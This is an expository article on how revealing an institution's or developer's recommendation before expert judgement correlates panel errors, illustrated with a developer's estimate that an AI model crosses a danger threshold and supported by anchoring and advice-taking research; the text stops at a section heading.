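# Independence of expert judgement when an institution's or automated system's recommendation is revealed first

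## What independence means and what a shared recommendation does to it

Expert judgements are independent when several experts, answering the same question, make unrelated mistakes. This independence is the main reason to consult a panel when one good expert would be cheaper. If one panellist guesses too high and another too low, their errors partly cancel, and the average tends to be closer to the truth than a typical single answer. Averaging does not remove an error that all the panellists share. A shared error can begin before the panel meets, when the briefing includes someone's conclusion alongside the evidence, such as an agency's provisional rating or a company's assessment of its own product.

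Suppose nine experts have to estimate the probability that a new AI model passes a danger threshold, a level of capability at which its developer has promised stronger safeguards. Before starting, they all read that the developer puts the probability at 2%. That figure is a recommendation, which here means any conclusion, rating or number that an institution, developer or automated system offers to an expert. It may also be an anchor, a value that someone sees before judging and that shifts their judgement towards it. If so, it is a shared anchor, because all nine experts read it.

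Panels have ways to stop experts from copying one another. One is the sealed estimate, which an expert records before seeing anyone else's and which stays on the record unchanged. Another is the Delphi method, in which panellists give anonymous estimates over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Both methods limit how much the nine panellists can influence each other, but neither removes the influence of the 2%, which came from outside the group and which all nine had read before anyone made an estimate.

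### Three meanings of independence

Calling a panel independent can mean any of three things. The first is that the judges have no contact, so they can't influence each other's opinions. The second is that their errors are uncorrelated given the truth, so someone who knows the right answer can't use one expert's underestimate to predict another expert's error. The third is that their judgements have no common cause except the truth, which rules out a shared briefing, shared training and shared bad data.

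The words "given the truth" matter because experts who are usually right will often agree for that reason alone. As Barnett notes in *Belief Dependence*, two people who each answer correctly five times in six will reach the same conclusion at least two-thirds of the time, even if they have never met. Agreement is harmful only when experts agree on wrong answers more often than their reliability would produce.

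In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) draw the causes of people's opinions as a network of arrows from cause to effect, and derive what the network implies about probabilities. If no opinion causes any other, the opinions are independent once every common cause is held fixed. They are guaranteed to be independent given the truth alone only if the truth is the only common cause. In the paper's courtroom example, sunnier weather makes jurors see more good in the defendant. So if one juror thinks the defendant is innocent, another is more likely to think so too, whatever the defendant did and even though neither juror influenced the other.

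The developer's 2% can affect the nine experts much as the sunshine affects the jurors. Even if an organiser fully met the no-contact condition by putting each expert in a separate room and sealing every estimate, the experts' errors would still tend to be in the same direction.

Sunshine has nothing to do with guilt, whereas a developer has presumably tested its model, so its figure carries some information. But good shared evidence also correlates errors when it misleads. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of a team of doctors deciding whether a woman is pregnant, using a test that returns a rare false negative. Each doctor reasons properly from the result, but all of them are likely to be wrong, and adding more doctors does not help.

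This limits the best-known argument for large panels, the jury theorem that later writers derived from a 1785 essay by the Marquis de Condorcet. A group votes between two options, one of which is correct. If all voters have the same probability of being right, above one half, and their votes are independent given the truth, then the probability of a correct majority rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. Both conclusions are controversial. The encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems* describes a research programme aimed partly at putting them on better premises and partly at deriving rival results, including some in which a small group does best. Lahno (2014), in *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth*, objects to the premise about competence. Under that premise, an expert's verdict is equally trustworthy whichever way it goes, which Lahno thinks is often untrue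 of people whom everyone would rightly call competent.

Dietrich and Spiekermann's replacement theorem allows for common causes. They divide problems into easy ones, where the evidence and circumstances favour the truth, and hard ones, where they mislead. As the group grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the share of problems that are easy. Suppose that experts are right 70% of the time on easy problems and 30% of the time on hard ones, and that one problem in five is hard. Each expert is then right 62% of the time overall. If the votes were independent given the truth, a very large panel would almost always be right, but because the misleading circumstances are common to all the experts, the majority can be right at most 80% of the time. A shared recommendation that is usually sound but occasionally badly wrong could create this pattern, and panels are presumably convened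 for the cases where it is badly wrong.

Goldman's *Experts* (2001) makes a similar point about a novice who hears two experts disagree and wonders whether to count how many others agree with each. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru because they hold the same opinions, but even a thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

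The proof takes one line of probability. Let H be the claim, X the first expert and Y the second. The weight of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if H is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if H is false. For two experts who both believe H, the weight is

[P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, H true) / P(Y believes H | X does, H false)]

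The left-hand factor is the evidence X supplies alone, and the right-hand factor is what Y adds. If Y follows X blindly, the right-hand factor is 1 divided by 1, so Y's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman points out that this can also happen when Y doesn't always follow X. If Y goes along with X 80% of the time whether H is true or false, the factor is still 1. He calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

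In this case, X is the developer, the claim is that the model is below the threshold, and Y is one of the nine experts. The calculation depends on whether the expert would have been less likely to agree if the developer had been wrong. It hardly matters whether that expert has ever spoken to the other eight.

An information cascade is a related failure in which people choose one after another, each seeing the earlier choices, until it becomes sensible for the next person to disregard their private evidence and follow the others. Later choices then add no new information. Dietrich and Spiekermann count cascades and opinion leaders among the harmful forms of dependence. Sealing the panellists' estimates prevents a cascade among them because nobody sees an earlier choice, but it doesn't affect the influence of an opinion leader who spoke before the panel met.

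### When a dependent judgement still counts

Goldman allows that an influenced judgement can still be worth having. An expert might listen to X's reasons, think of objections that X never considered, find that they fail, and only then concur. If the claim were false, one of those objections might have succeeded, so the right-hand factor is greater than 1.

In 2013 the philosopher Jennifer Lackey distinguished people who parrot a source from people who depend on it autonomously, meaning they assess its reliability, stay alert to contrary evidence and compare what they hear with what they already believe. She argues that autonomous agreement generally adds support, even when it depends on the source. Barnett sets out her argument and partly resists it.

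Barnett uses the example of a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, and Chad checks what he copies, catching half of her mistakes and never changing a correct answer. Beth's answer alone is 83% likely to be right. If Chad ends up agreeing with her, the odds that it is right rise from 5:1 to 10:1, and the probability rises to 91%. But if Chad always keeps Beth's answer, however long he spends examining it, his agreement adds no evidence that it is right. Barnett's general test is whether an observer who knew Beth's answer and how Chad works could have predicted Chad's answer with certainty.

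This distinction greatly affects how strong a panel's agreement is as evidence. Suppose each of nine experts has read the developer's claim that the model is below the threshold, and each would concur 90% of the time if the claim were true and 60% of the time if it were false. One concurrence multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 1.5. If the experts would catch or miss a mistake independently of one another, nine concurrences multiply the odds by 1.5 to the ninth power, or about 38, so a unanimous panel is strong evidence despite the shared briefing. If they all check the claim in the same way, say by rereading the developer's own test results, they will catch or miss the same mistake together, and nine concurrences still multiply the odds by only 1.5.

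Barnett has an example of this too. Millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by the same rule of thumb, which is right 90% of the time and which nobody misapplies. Even if they all discovered the rule in isolation from each other, their unanimous verdict still deserves 90% confidence, the same as one person's.

In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady (2007) offers another, qualified defence of siding with the larger group. He denies that Goldman's principle holds in general and objects to an assumption in the formal argument. Alexandra (2014), in *What to Believe Now*, a review of Coady's later book of that name, explains the main idea behind this defence, meta-expertise, which is the ability to tell who else knows the subject. Climate scientists who have not checked a colleague's result may still be good judges of whose results to accept. If most of them accept one colleague's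 claim and reject a rival's, that is evidence for the claim, even if none has redone the analysis.

This is a fair reply to Goldman, but it applies poorly to the nine experts. Coady's scientists choose among rival sources, and the information comes from their choice. The nine saw only one figure, supplied by a developer that wants to release the model. Their deference may show that they regard the developer as competent and honest in general. In Barnett's treatment of copying from a vetted source, an observer who already knows that Chad has examined Beth's record and trusts her learns nothing more from the fact that he copied her answer on this question. Similarly, a decision-maker who already knows that the experts respect the developer learns little about this particular model from their deference.

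Varied answers are not necessarily independent either. In another of Barnett's cases, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. He is fairly reliable, and nobody could predict his answer with certainty, but it is useless to someone who has seen Beth's because it adds only the result of a die roll. If nine experts each adjusted the developer's 2% up or down on a whim, their estimates would have a credible-looking spread but contain no knowledge beyond the developer's.

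### The arithmetic of a shared anchor

With numerical estimates one can calculate what the panel loses. Let T be the truth, R the recommendation, and x the estimate that a given expert would have reached without seeing R. Having seen it, the expert moves some fraction w of the way towards it, whether from reasonable deference or from the plain pull of a number. The expert's report is then

report = (1 − w) × x + w × R

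Averaging the reports of all n experts and subtracting the truth gives the panel's error:

panel error = (1 − w) × (average of the experts' own errors) + w × (R − T)

If the experts' own errors are unrelated and have a standard deviation of σ, their average has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so the left-hand part shrinks as the panel grows. The right-hand part is identical in every report, so averaging doesn't reduce it, however large the panel is.

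In an illustrative case, the true value, meaning the probability that a full and competent reading of all the evidence would support, is 10%. The experts' own estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and w is 0.4. Without the recommendation, the average of the nine estimates is correct in expectation, and its root-mean-square error, the usual measure of typical error, is 6/√9, or 2 points. With the 2% recommendation, the expected average falls to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2, or 6.8%, and the spread of the individual reports shrinks from 6 points to 3.6. The panel's average now has a random error of 1.2 points and a fixed displacement of 3.2 points, so its root-mean-square error is √(1.2² + 3.2²), or about 3.4 points.

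So the panel agrees more but is less accurate. Worse, an outsider who reads only the reports will mistake the agreement for precision. From a spread of 3.6 points among nine people, a statistician would calculate a standard error of 1.2 points, about a third of the real typical error. Two standard errors either side of 6.8% gives a range of 4.4% to 9.2%, which excludes the true value.

In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) found that agreement among experts did not predict how well their panel performed. The study used records of structured expert judgement from real panels, whose forecasts can be compared with what later happened.

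Reading the briefing and moving towards its recommendation reduces each expert's typical error from 6 points to about 4.8 (the square root of 3.6² + 3.2²), but makes the panel's average less accurate. A lone expert's mistakes are mostly personal, and a recommendation dilutes them, even one that is 8 points out. A panel has already removed most of its members' personal mistakes by averaging, so it benefits little from the recommendation, and averaging does not reduce the error that the recommendation gives them all.

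The recommendation can help the panel, too, if it is accurate enough. Comparing the panel's squared error with and without it gives the condition

|R − T| < (σ/√n) × √((2 − w)/w)

When w is 0.4, the last factor is 2, so nine experts whose estimates have a spread of 6 points gain from any recommendation with an error under 4 points. If the developer had written 7% instead of 2%, reading the recommendation would have improved the panel's answer. This limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of experts.

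| Number of experts | Typical panel error, no recommendation | Typical panel error, recommendation 8 points too low | Largest recommendation error that does no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| 36 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

Seeing the 2% makes one expert more accurate, makes almost no difference for two, and makes any larger group less accurate. With a hundred experts, the typical error is more than five times what it would have been without the 2%, and almost all of it is the 40% of the developer's error that the experts now share.

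The problem can also arise when the experts are not gullible. Suppose a lone expert knows that the developer's figures typically miss by 8 points, with no bias in either direction. The best weight to give them is 36/(36 + 64), or 0.36, which is close to the 0.4 in the example. For the average of nine experts, the best weight is 4/(4 + 64), or about 0.06. So if each expert uses a weight of 0.4, which is almost right for someone working alone, the group's average will give the recommendation nearly seven times the best weight.

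The derivation assumes that the experts' own estimates are unrelated, but on real panels they seldom are. If those estimates already had a correlation of 0.3, the panel's typical error without the recommendation would be 3.7 points, and the 2% would raise it only to 3.9. Any recommendation less than about 7.4 points out would then make the panel more accurate. A shared anchor does the most damage to panels whose experts were the most independent before seeing it.

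The experts may also share a bias. If all nine tended to guess 5 points too high, a recommendation 8 points too low would nearly cancel their bias, leaving an expected error of 0.2 points. Nobody could count on the biases cancelling, but someone who believes that outside reviewers are systematically alarmist has a coherent reason to want the developer's number in the briefing.

Finally, the calculation assumes that very large errors are rare. Cooke found that experts' percentage errors were very fat-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are common enough to make an average settle slowly or not at all. In the same data, adding experts improved statistical accuracy, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, but worsened the average percentage error. Dependence between the experts' central estimates worsened statistical accuracy but improved the average percentage error.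 A shared pull towards a reasonable number may therefore protect a panel from its most extreme member, an effect the figures above leave out.

### How many experts the panel is worth

A standard way to express the loss is to ask how many independent experts would be as informative as the dependent ones at hand. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, with upper limits on precision that they describe as remarkably low. When all n experts are equally accurate and every pair of errors has the same correlation r, the effective number of experts is

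n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula follows from the variance of an average. If each error has variance σ², the average of n errors has variance σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n, while the average of m independent errors has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of experts. Nine experts count as nine when r is zero, but as only 2.6 when r is 0.3. Because the formula approaches 1/r as n grows, adding more experts with that same correlation of 0.3 could never raise the effective number above about 3.3. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) examines how much one more correlated expert contributes, which is usually very little.

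Measured correlations are often much higher than 0.3. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) reviews several sets. In one, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts had a mean correlation of 0.60. By the formula, those thirteen people are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones. Correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.79 among medical experts and from 0.84 to 0.97 among sports forecasters. However, the formula needs the correlation between errors, and forecasts also correlate because they track the same truth. Where a figure describes the forecasts themselves, it makes the panel look more redundant than it is.

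Broomell and Budescu also model where such correlations come from. Each expert's opinion is a weighted sum of the available cues plus some private noise. Opinions correlate more when the cues resemble each other and when the experts weight them alike, and less when there is more private noise. In this model, a recommendation in the briefing is one more cue that every expert sees, and in the running example every expert gives it a weight of 0.4.

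Assume that the developer's error varies from one model to the next, is typically 8 points, and is as often high as low. Each expert's squared error is then 12.96 from the private part plus 10.24 from the recommendation, or 23.2 in total. The experts share only the part from the recommendation, so r for the nine is 10.24/23.2, or 0.44. The effective number of experts is almost exactly two, and it cannot exceed 2.3 for a panel of any size. Both figures count experts with the smaller individual error of 4.8 points. The panel of nine is as accurate as a panel of three experts who had never seen the recommendation.

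This correlation can't be seen in the answers to a single question. The nine reports cluster around 6.8%, and they would cluster just as closely if the true value were 6.8%. One would need many questions with known answers to notice that the panel's errors follow the developer's.

The same reasoning applies to choosing an additional expert. Broomell and Budescu cite Robin Hogarth's result that adding people who lower a group's average correlation helps more than adding the people with the best individual records. In the running example, a tenth expert who has read the 2% reduces the panel's typical error from 3.42 points to 3.40. A tenth expert of the same ability who has not read it reduces the error to 3.0, if that expert's estimate gets about a quarter of the total weight.

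### Counting the recommendation twice

Suppose the official who commissioned the panel treats the developer's 2% and the panel's 6.8% as separate opinions and averages them to get 4.4%. The official meant to weight the developer and the experts equally, but the developer's number already had 40% of the weight in the panel's figure. The developer's number therefore has 70% of the weight in the final answer (50% plus 40% of the other 50%), and the experts' own judgement has 30%.

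If the nine had never seen the recommendation, their expected average would have been 10%, and splitting the difference would have given 6%. Under a rule that requires extra safeguards above 5%, the two procedures lead to opposite decisions about the same model, with the same experts and developer.

The double counting also distorts how the official reads the disagreement. Independent experts would have given an estimate five times the developer's and 8 points away from it, a gap large enough to give the official reason to question the testing. Instead, the official sees a gap of 4.8 points, which looks like the ordinary difference between an optimistic company and a cautious panel and might even be taken as partial confirmation. In Goldman's terms, the official has multiplied in the developer's evidence once directly and again through each expert's opinion.

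Decision analysts have long treated this as a separate problem. *Combining Overlapping Information*, for instance, deals with a decision-maker who has to form a single view from several experts' opinions, which he believes depend on each other because the experts share information. In the running example, an official who knew that w was 0.4 could recover the experts' own 10% by subtracting 0.4 × 2 from 6.8 and dividing the result by 0.6. But that requires knowing how far each expert moved, and an expert who read the 2% before forming any view has no earlier estimate on record to compare against.

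## How a revealed recommendation changes one expert's judgement

The panel formula described each expert's response to a recommendation with one number, w, the fraction of the distance they move from their unprompted estimate towards the recommendation. Several mental processes can produce that movement, and a procedure that blocks one may not affect the others. For example, one of the nine experts would have said 10% unprompted, but reads the developer's figure of 2%, studies the test results and reports 6.8%. This expert may have started at 2% and adjusted too little, searched mainly for evidence that fits 2%, trusted the developer for good reasons, or been reluctant to contradict it.

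### Four routes to the same number

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1974 that people who see a number before making an estimate start from that number, adjust it in the direction that seems right, and stop too soon. They spun a wheel of fortune, asked people whether African countries made up a higher or lower percentage of the United Nations' members than the number it showed, and then asked them to estimate the actual percentage. The median answer was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among people who had seen 65.

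If the expert arrived at 6.8% this way, more effort might have moved the estimate closer to 10%. The evidence for this account is mixed. In one experiment, participants were less likely to move at least 6 units from an anchor when the limit was 6 than when it was 15, so people seem to avoid adjustments that look extreme. But Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, looked for the one-directional movement away from the anchor that the theory requires and found no evidence of it.

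A rival theory, selective accessibility, holds that an anchor changes which evidence comes to mind. As Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues explain in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (2021), people first consider whether the true value might equal the anchor, which makes them recall supporting knowledge, and then base their estimate on what they have recalled. An expert who has read 2% would readily recall the dangerous tasks that the model failed and might pass over those it nearly completed. The expert's written reasons would then shift along with the estimate, so the report would still look well argued.

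Scientists judge evidence by whether it fits what they already think. Jonathan Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, gave research reports to advanced graduate students and surveyed practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy. Both groups rated reports that agreed with their beliefs as better research. However, these were the participants' own beliefs, and a figure that an expert has just read may influence them less.

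Other psychologists think that an anchor changes only how people turn an impression into a number, a theory known as scale distortion. In some court experiments, a higher demand from the plaintiff raised the damages that people awarded without changing how badly hurt they thought the plaintiff was. Similarly, in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2007), irrelevant numbers had large effects on doctors' estimates of risk, but the doctors chose the same treatments whichever number they had seen. In the running example, a rule turns the nine experts' number into a release decision at 5%, so an anchor that distorts only the number can still change the decision. This would be less of a concern if the experts made the decision directly.

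Reasonable trust is different because it need not be a mistake. Collins, in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, gives the example of someone pricing a four-bedroom house who starts from the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door. That price is informative, and a buyer who ignored it would do worse. This kind of trust should rise with the source's reliability and disappear when the source is worthless, but it does not disappear completely. In four experiments, people moved towards advice that the researchers had told them was useless, and the effect remained after the analysis accounted for any deliberate use of the advice.

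Reluctance to contradict the source affects the expert's report but may not change their private opinion. This reluctance should be strongest when the developer will read the report, knows who wrote it and might hire the expert again.

| Route | What it predicts | Can anonymity for the expert reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Too little adjustment | The estimate stops short of where the expert would have landed unprompted | No |
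| Selective search | The expert's reasons shift along with the number | No |
| Reasonable trust | Influence follows the source's reliability and disappears when the source is worthless | No |
| Reluctance to contradict | The report differs from what the expert privately thinks | Yes, if nobody can work out who wrote it |

Laboratory studies give some idea of how much advice influences people who have little reason to be polite. Of 129 groups of participants in such studies, 111 dealt with their adviser through a computer, and most of the exchanges were anonymous. On average, people moved 39% of the way towards the advice. Holding people accountable for their judgements may not reduce this influence either, since Brewer and colleagues found that it did not reduce anchoring in the doctors they studied.

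We can learn little from these experiments about how strong the reluctance becomes when an expert's next contract depends on the developer. The wish to agree may matter even among strangers. When people knew nothing about an adviser's quality, they moved 55% of the way towards the adviser's answer on subjective or uncertain questions and 35% on questions with a definite answer. They may have wanted to agree on matters of opinion, or they may have known that they were unsure. The probability that a new model passes a danger threshold is closer to the uncertain kind of question, and if the expert moved 55% of the way, they would report 5.6%.

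### Two measures of influence

Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, made the strength of an anchor measurable. They first asked a calibration group to estimate a set of quantities with no anchor. They then took the 15th and 85th percentiles of those answers as a low and a high anchor, and asked new participants whether the true value was above or below one of them before asking for an estimate. The anchoring index is

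anchoring index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel experiment, the index was (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 0.36.

The weight of advice comes from a different procedure, the judge-advisor system, which researchers trace to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. One person, the judge, makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and may then revise. The weight of advice is

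weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In an example from Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), a judge starts at 150, receives advice of 163 and revises to 155. The judge has moved 5 of the 13 units towards the advice, which gives the advice a weight of 0.38.

Calculating the weight of advice requires a first estimate, so it suits the judgement-first order, where the expert commits to a number before seeing the recommendation. The anchoring index works in the recommendation-first order, but it requires two groups who have seen different numbers and gives no score for any single expert. In the panel formula, where every expert moves the same fraction w, the index equals w. If a second panel had read 20% instead of 2%, its expected average would have been 14% instead of 6.8%. The averages would differ by 7.2 points and the recommendations by 18, giving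 an index of 0.4.

The average weight people give to advice can also describe almost none of them individually. In more than 100,000 responses from 49 judge-advisor studies, people frequently kept their own estimate or adopted the advice outright. If four experts in ten copied the developer's 2% and the rest ignored it, the expected panel average would be 6.8%, the same as if every expert had moved 40% of the way towards the developer's figure. But a cluster of answers at exactly 2% would be a sign to the official that some experts had copied.

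The usual calculation also has a small upward bias, because researchers typically record a zero when someone moves away from the advice. Suppose a judge starts at 10%, sees advice of 2%, and changes to 8% or 12% with equal probability. The true weights are 0.25 and −0.25, which average 0, but the recorded weights are 0.25 and 0, which average 0.125. Most revisions fall between the first estimate and the advice, so the bias accounts for only a little of the measured influence.

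### How large the effects are

The largest meta-analysis of anchoring, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, pools 2,601 effect sizes. In the 1,280 that compare a high anchor with a low one, the two groups' averages differ by 0.825 standard deviations, and the difference stays large after corrections for unpublished null results. The nine experts' estimates have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, so the equivalent gap would be about 5 percentage points. The effect was smaller or absent when people saw the anchor only incidentally, when it measured something else, when it was random, or when the researchers offered incentives or tried to remove the bias. The first three exceptions do not apply to the developer's 2%, because it is a deliberate answer to the same question the experts face.

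Bystranowski and colleagues reviewed 29 studies of legal judgements, such as damages and prison terms, with 8,549 participants. Anchored groups differed from groups with no anchor by 0.58 standard deviations, and high-anchor groups from low-anchor groups by 0.91. Correcting for publication bias reduced these differences to 0.40 and 0.62. In the comparisons with unanchored groups, irrelevant anchors had an effect of 0.52 and relevant ones 0.59. One would expect a much larger gap if reasonable trust explained most of the influence. However, in the comparisons of high with low anchors, the effect was 0.72 for irrelevant numbers and 1.08 for numbers from a party to the dispute, so a source's connection with the case may increase its influence.

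The plaintiff's demand is the closest legal parallel to a developer's figure because it comes from someone who knows the facts and wants a particular result. Its effect compared with no anchor was 0.82, significantly larger than that of the other anchors. The defendant's counteroffer had an effect of 0.24, although that estimate rests on only four results.

Anchoring affected legal professionals only slightly less than laypeople. Compared with unanchored groups, the effect size was 0.49 for professionals and 0.64 for laypeople. Between high and low anchors, it was 0.84 for professionals and 0.94 for laypeople. Neither difference between professionals and laypeople was statistically significant, and the professionals included some law students. But *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the large meta-analysis, lists knowledge among the factors that weaken anchoring, and a preregistered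 experiment with 1,968 people confirmed that it does.

Both findings could be right if the protection comes from knowing the quantity in question. Judges do not learn from legal training what sum an injury is worth. Similarly, an AI expert may understand language models very well and still have little idea how likely a particular new model is to pass a threshold.

Officials have no dependable way to recruit experts who resist anchors. Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 anchored estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and concluded that existing measures do not reliably distinguish one person's susceptibility from another's.

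Across 129 data sets with 17,296 participants, people gave advice an average weight of 0.39. This is close to the 0.4 in the running example and above the 0.2 to 0.3 that Himmelstein and Budescu give as common. The data showed signs of publication bias, so the true average may be lower. People gave a weight of 0.48 to advisers they believed were good, 0.38 to those described neutrally and 0.32 to those they believed were poor, though the last two did not differ significantly. Reputation therefore explains part of the movement, but a poor reputation reduced it surprisingly little. In the full analysis, beliefs about the adviser's quality predicted the weight, while incentives for accuracy did not.

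For one person with one equally good adviser, averaging the two estimates gives the advice a weight of 0.5. A person who moves only 39% of the way therefore uses the advice too little, which is why these weights are commonly considered too low. But when nine experts share the same adviser, a weight that suits each of them separately is far too high for their average, as the panel formula showed.

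### Why a sincere claim of independence is weak evidence

An expert who has read the 2% could try to set it aside and report what they would have thought without it. *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis* (Koehler and Beauregard, 2006) tested whether people can do this. Canadian students estimated the years of 100 historical events, such as the founding of the Hudson's Bay Company, and were shown an earlier student's guesses. Unexposed students made each estimate before seeing the earlier guess, and exposed students saw the guess first.

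In the third experiment, with 88 students, the researchers told the exposed group to give the estimate they would have made without seeing the earlier guess. All the students then gave a final estimate that could use that guess. The unexposed students' first estimates were typically 57 years from the earlier guess, while the exposed students' were typically 22 years from it. (Both figures are averages on a logarithmic scale, which limits the influence of a few very large misses.) The unexposed students' final estimates, made with the guess in view, were also typically 22 years from it. The exposed students were therefore as close to the guess when trying to ignore it as the others were when free to use it.

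The exposed students also trusted the guess more. In all three experiments, everyone judged the probability that the true year lay within a set range around the earlier guess. By then both groups had the same information, so they would have been equally confident if they had used the advice purely rationally. The exposed groups were more confident by 3.4 to 5.6 percentage points, reaching 54.4% against 48.8% in the third experiment, although the range contained the right year only 15% of the time. The difference disappeared once the analysis allowed for how close each student's own estimate was to the guess. Koehler and Beauregard call this an illusion of confirmation, in which people treat an estimate already influenced by the advice as independent support for it.

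Asking people about the influence did not remove the illusion. In the second experiment, some exposed students rated how much the earlier guess had affected them, and the most common answer was 10 out of 10. Their estimates and confidence were still much the same as those of exposed students who gave no rating. Students who reported more influence gave estimates closer to the guess (a correlation of −0.67 between rating and distance). An admission of influence is therefore informative, although some students may have based their rating on how close the two numbers were.

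A reviewer's denial of influence is much less informative. Suppose 95% of independent reviewers would sincerely say they had reached their own view, and 80% of influenced reviewers would too. The statement then multiplies the odds of independence by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, which raises an even chance to 54%. Influenced reviewers can honestly make this mistake because they never made an estimate without the recommendation and have to reconstruct one with it already in mind.

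The same mistake leads an expert to count the recommendation twice. In the third experiment, exposed students gave their "own" estimate a weight of 0.68 in their final answer and the adviser's estimate 0.32. Suppose an expert would have said 10%, but reads the developer's figure of 2% first and forms a supposedly independent estimate of 7%. Giving the developer's figure a weight of 0.32 at this point produces a final answer of 5.4%. The expert would sincerely say that the developer's figure had about a third of the weight, but measured from the original 10%, it had 57.5%.

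Students guessing dates are an imperfect stand-in for specialists, who may have firmer initial views to recover. Koehler and Beauregard also point out that the hidden influence might improve accuracy, because people tend to give advice too little weight. That would help a lone judge, but an official cannot subtract the hidden influence by asking experts how far they moved.

In the original judge-advisor work, Sniezek and Buckley gave people two advisers' answers to general-knowledge questions. People who saw those answers before choosing their own were more overconfident than people who made an initial choice before seeing them.

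### When people push away from advice

*Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) is the best evidence on the other side. In five studies, people who saw advice first gave fewer estimates close to it than people who judged first and then revised. In one study, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, 605 people guessed the age of a person in a photograph and could earn a small bonus for coming within three years. Half received advice before seeing the photograph. The advice was the median guess of a separate group, although participants believed it came from one other person.

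People who guessed first often found that the advice was near their own answer, gained confidence in the advice and moved closer to it. People who saw the advice first had no such confirmation. They started from the suggested age, asked themselves whether the face looked older or younger, and chose an answer slightly above or below it. They also had less confidence in the advice. In another study, people who saw the advice first were more likely to judge it unfavourably and to look for further cues. Rader and colleagues found the same pattern in classic anchoring tasks when the anchor was a median value.

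This suggests that seeing a recommendation first does not always make people defer to it. It also conflicts with Koehler and Beauregard's result, in which exposure raised confidence in the advice. The quality of the advice probably explains much of the difference. A median is near the middle of what people would say unaided, so many independent guesses are already close to it and exposure can't bring them much closer. Koehler and Beauregard used one student's guesses as advice, and these were often decades away from what others would have said.

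A further experiment by Rader and colleagues supports this explanation. Some of the 1,232 participants received extreme advice, such as that a 40-year-old man was 20 or 60. Those who saw it before judging were pulled towards it and became less accurate. Even when the advice was good, people who saw it first lost some accuracy by pushing away from it, and those who judged first did better overall. People were more accurate with advice in either order than with none, which agrees with the earlier arithmetic for a lone expert.

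Whether a recommendation pulls experts' estimates toward it or pushes them away depends on how far it is from what they would otherwise say. The nine experts' own estimates centre on 10% with a standard deviation of 6 points. If they follow a bell curve, only about 9% of them would fall below the developer's 2%, which makes it a more extreme anchor than Jacowitz and Kahneman's 15th percentile, so it would probably pull the estimates toward it. A push away is more likely when the developer's figure is close to the average the experts would give on their own, and a shared anchor would then spread little error.

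An expert who moves away from the recommended figure may still depend on it. The report is not independent if it would have changed had the briefing contained a different number. Suppose an expert distrusts developers and always adds 3 percentage points to their figure. If the briefing gives 2%, the expert reports 5%, and if it gives 4%, the expert reports 7%. The report never matches the developer's figure, yet its anchoring index is 1, the same as for an expert who copies the figure.

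Experts who react against the recommendation can also overshoot. Suppose each of the nine moves their unprompted estimate away from the developer's 2% by a fifth of the gap between the two, which makes w equal to −0.2. The developer's mistake still affects every report, but in the opposite direction, so their expected average becomes 11.6%. The random error of that average rises from 2 points to 2.4. The typical total error is 2.9 points, which is less than the 3.4 under deference but more than the 2.0 they would have had without the recommendation.

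The extra search for cues is a stronger argument for showing the recommendation first. An expert who looks for flaws in the 2% figure may find a test that everyone else missed, and a report based on that test adds information. But the developer's figure still influences where the experts look. If all nine read 2%, they may all look for overlooked dangers, whereas a figure of 20% would have led them to look for overlooked safeguards.

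Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, tested the effect on averages directly by studying people who included their own number when asking for advice. A summary in OBHDP (2024), the newsletter of the journal that published the work, gives the example of someone who asks how long a project will take and adds, "Do you think 8 weeks is enough time?" In five preregistered studies with 6,981 participants, advice-seekers who included a number gained less from averaging opinions, because the number gave those opinions a shared source of error. If pushing away from the number had restored the advisers' independence, averaging would have helped these advice-seekers as much as it helped those who asked an open question.

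## How Delphi and other sealed-estimate methods protect the first judgement

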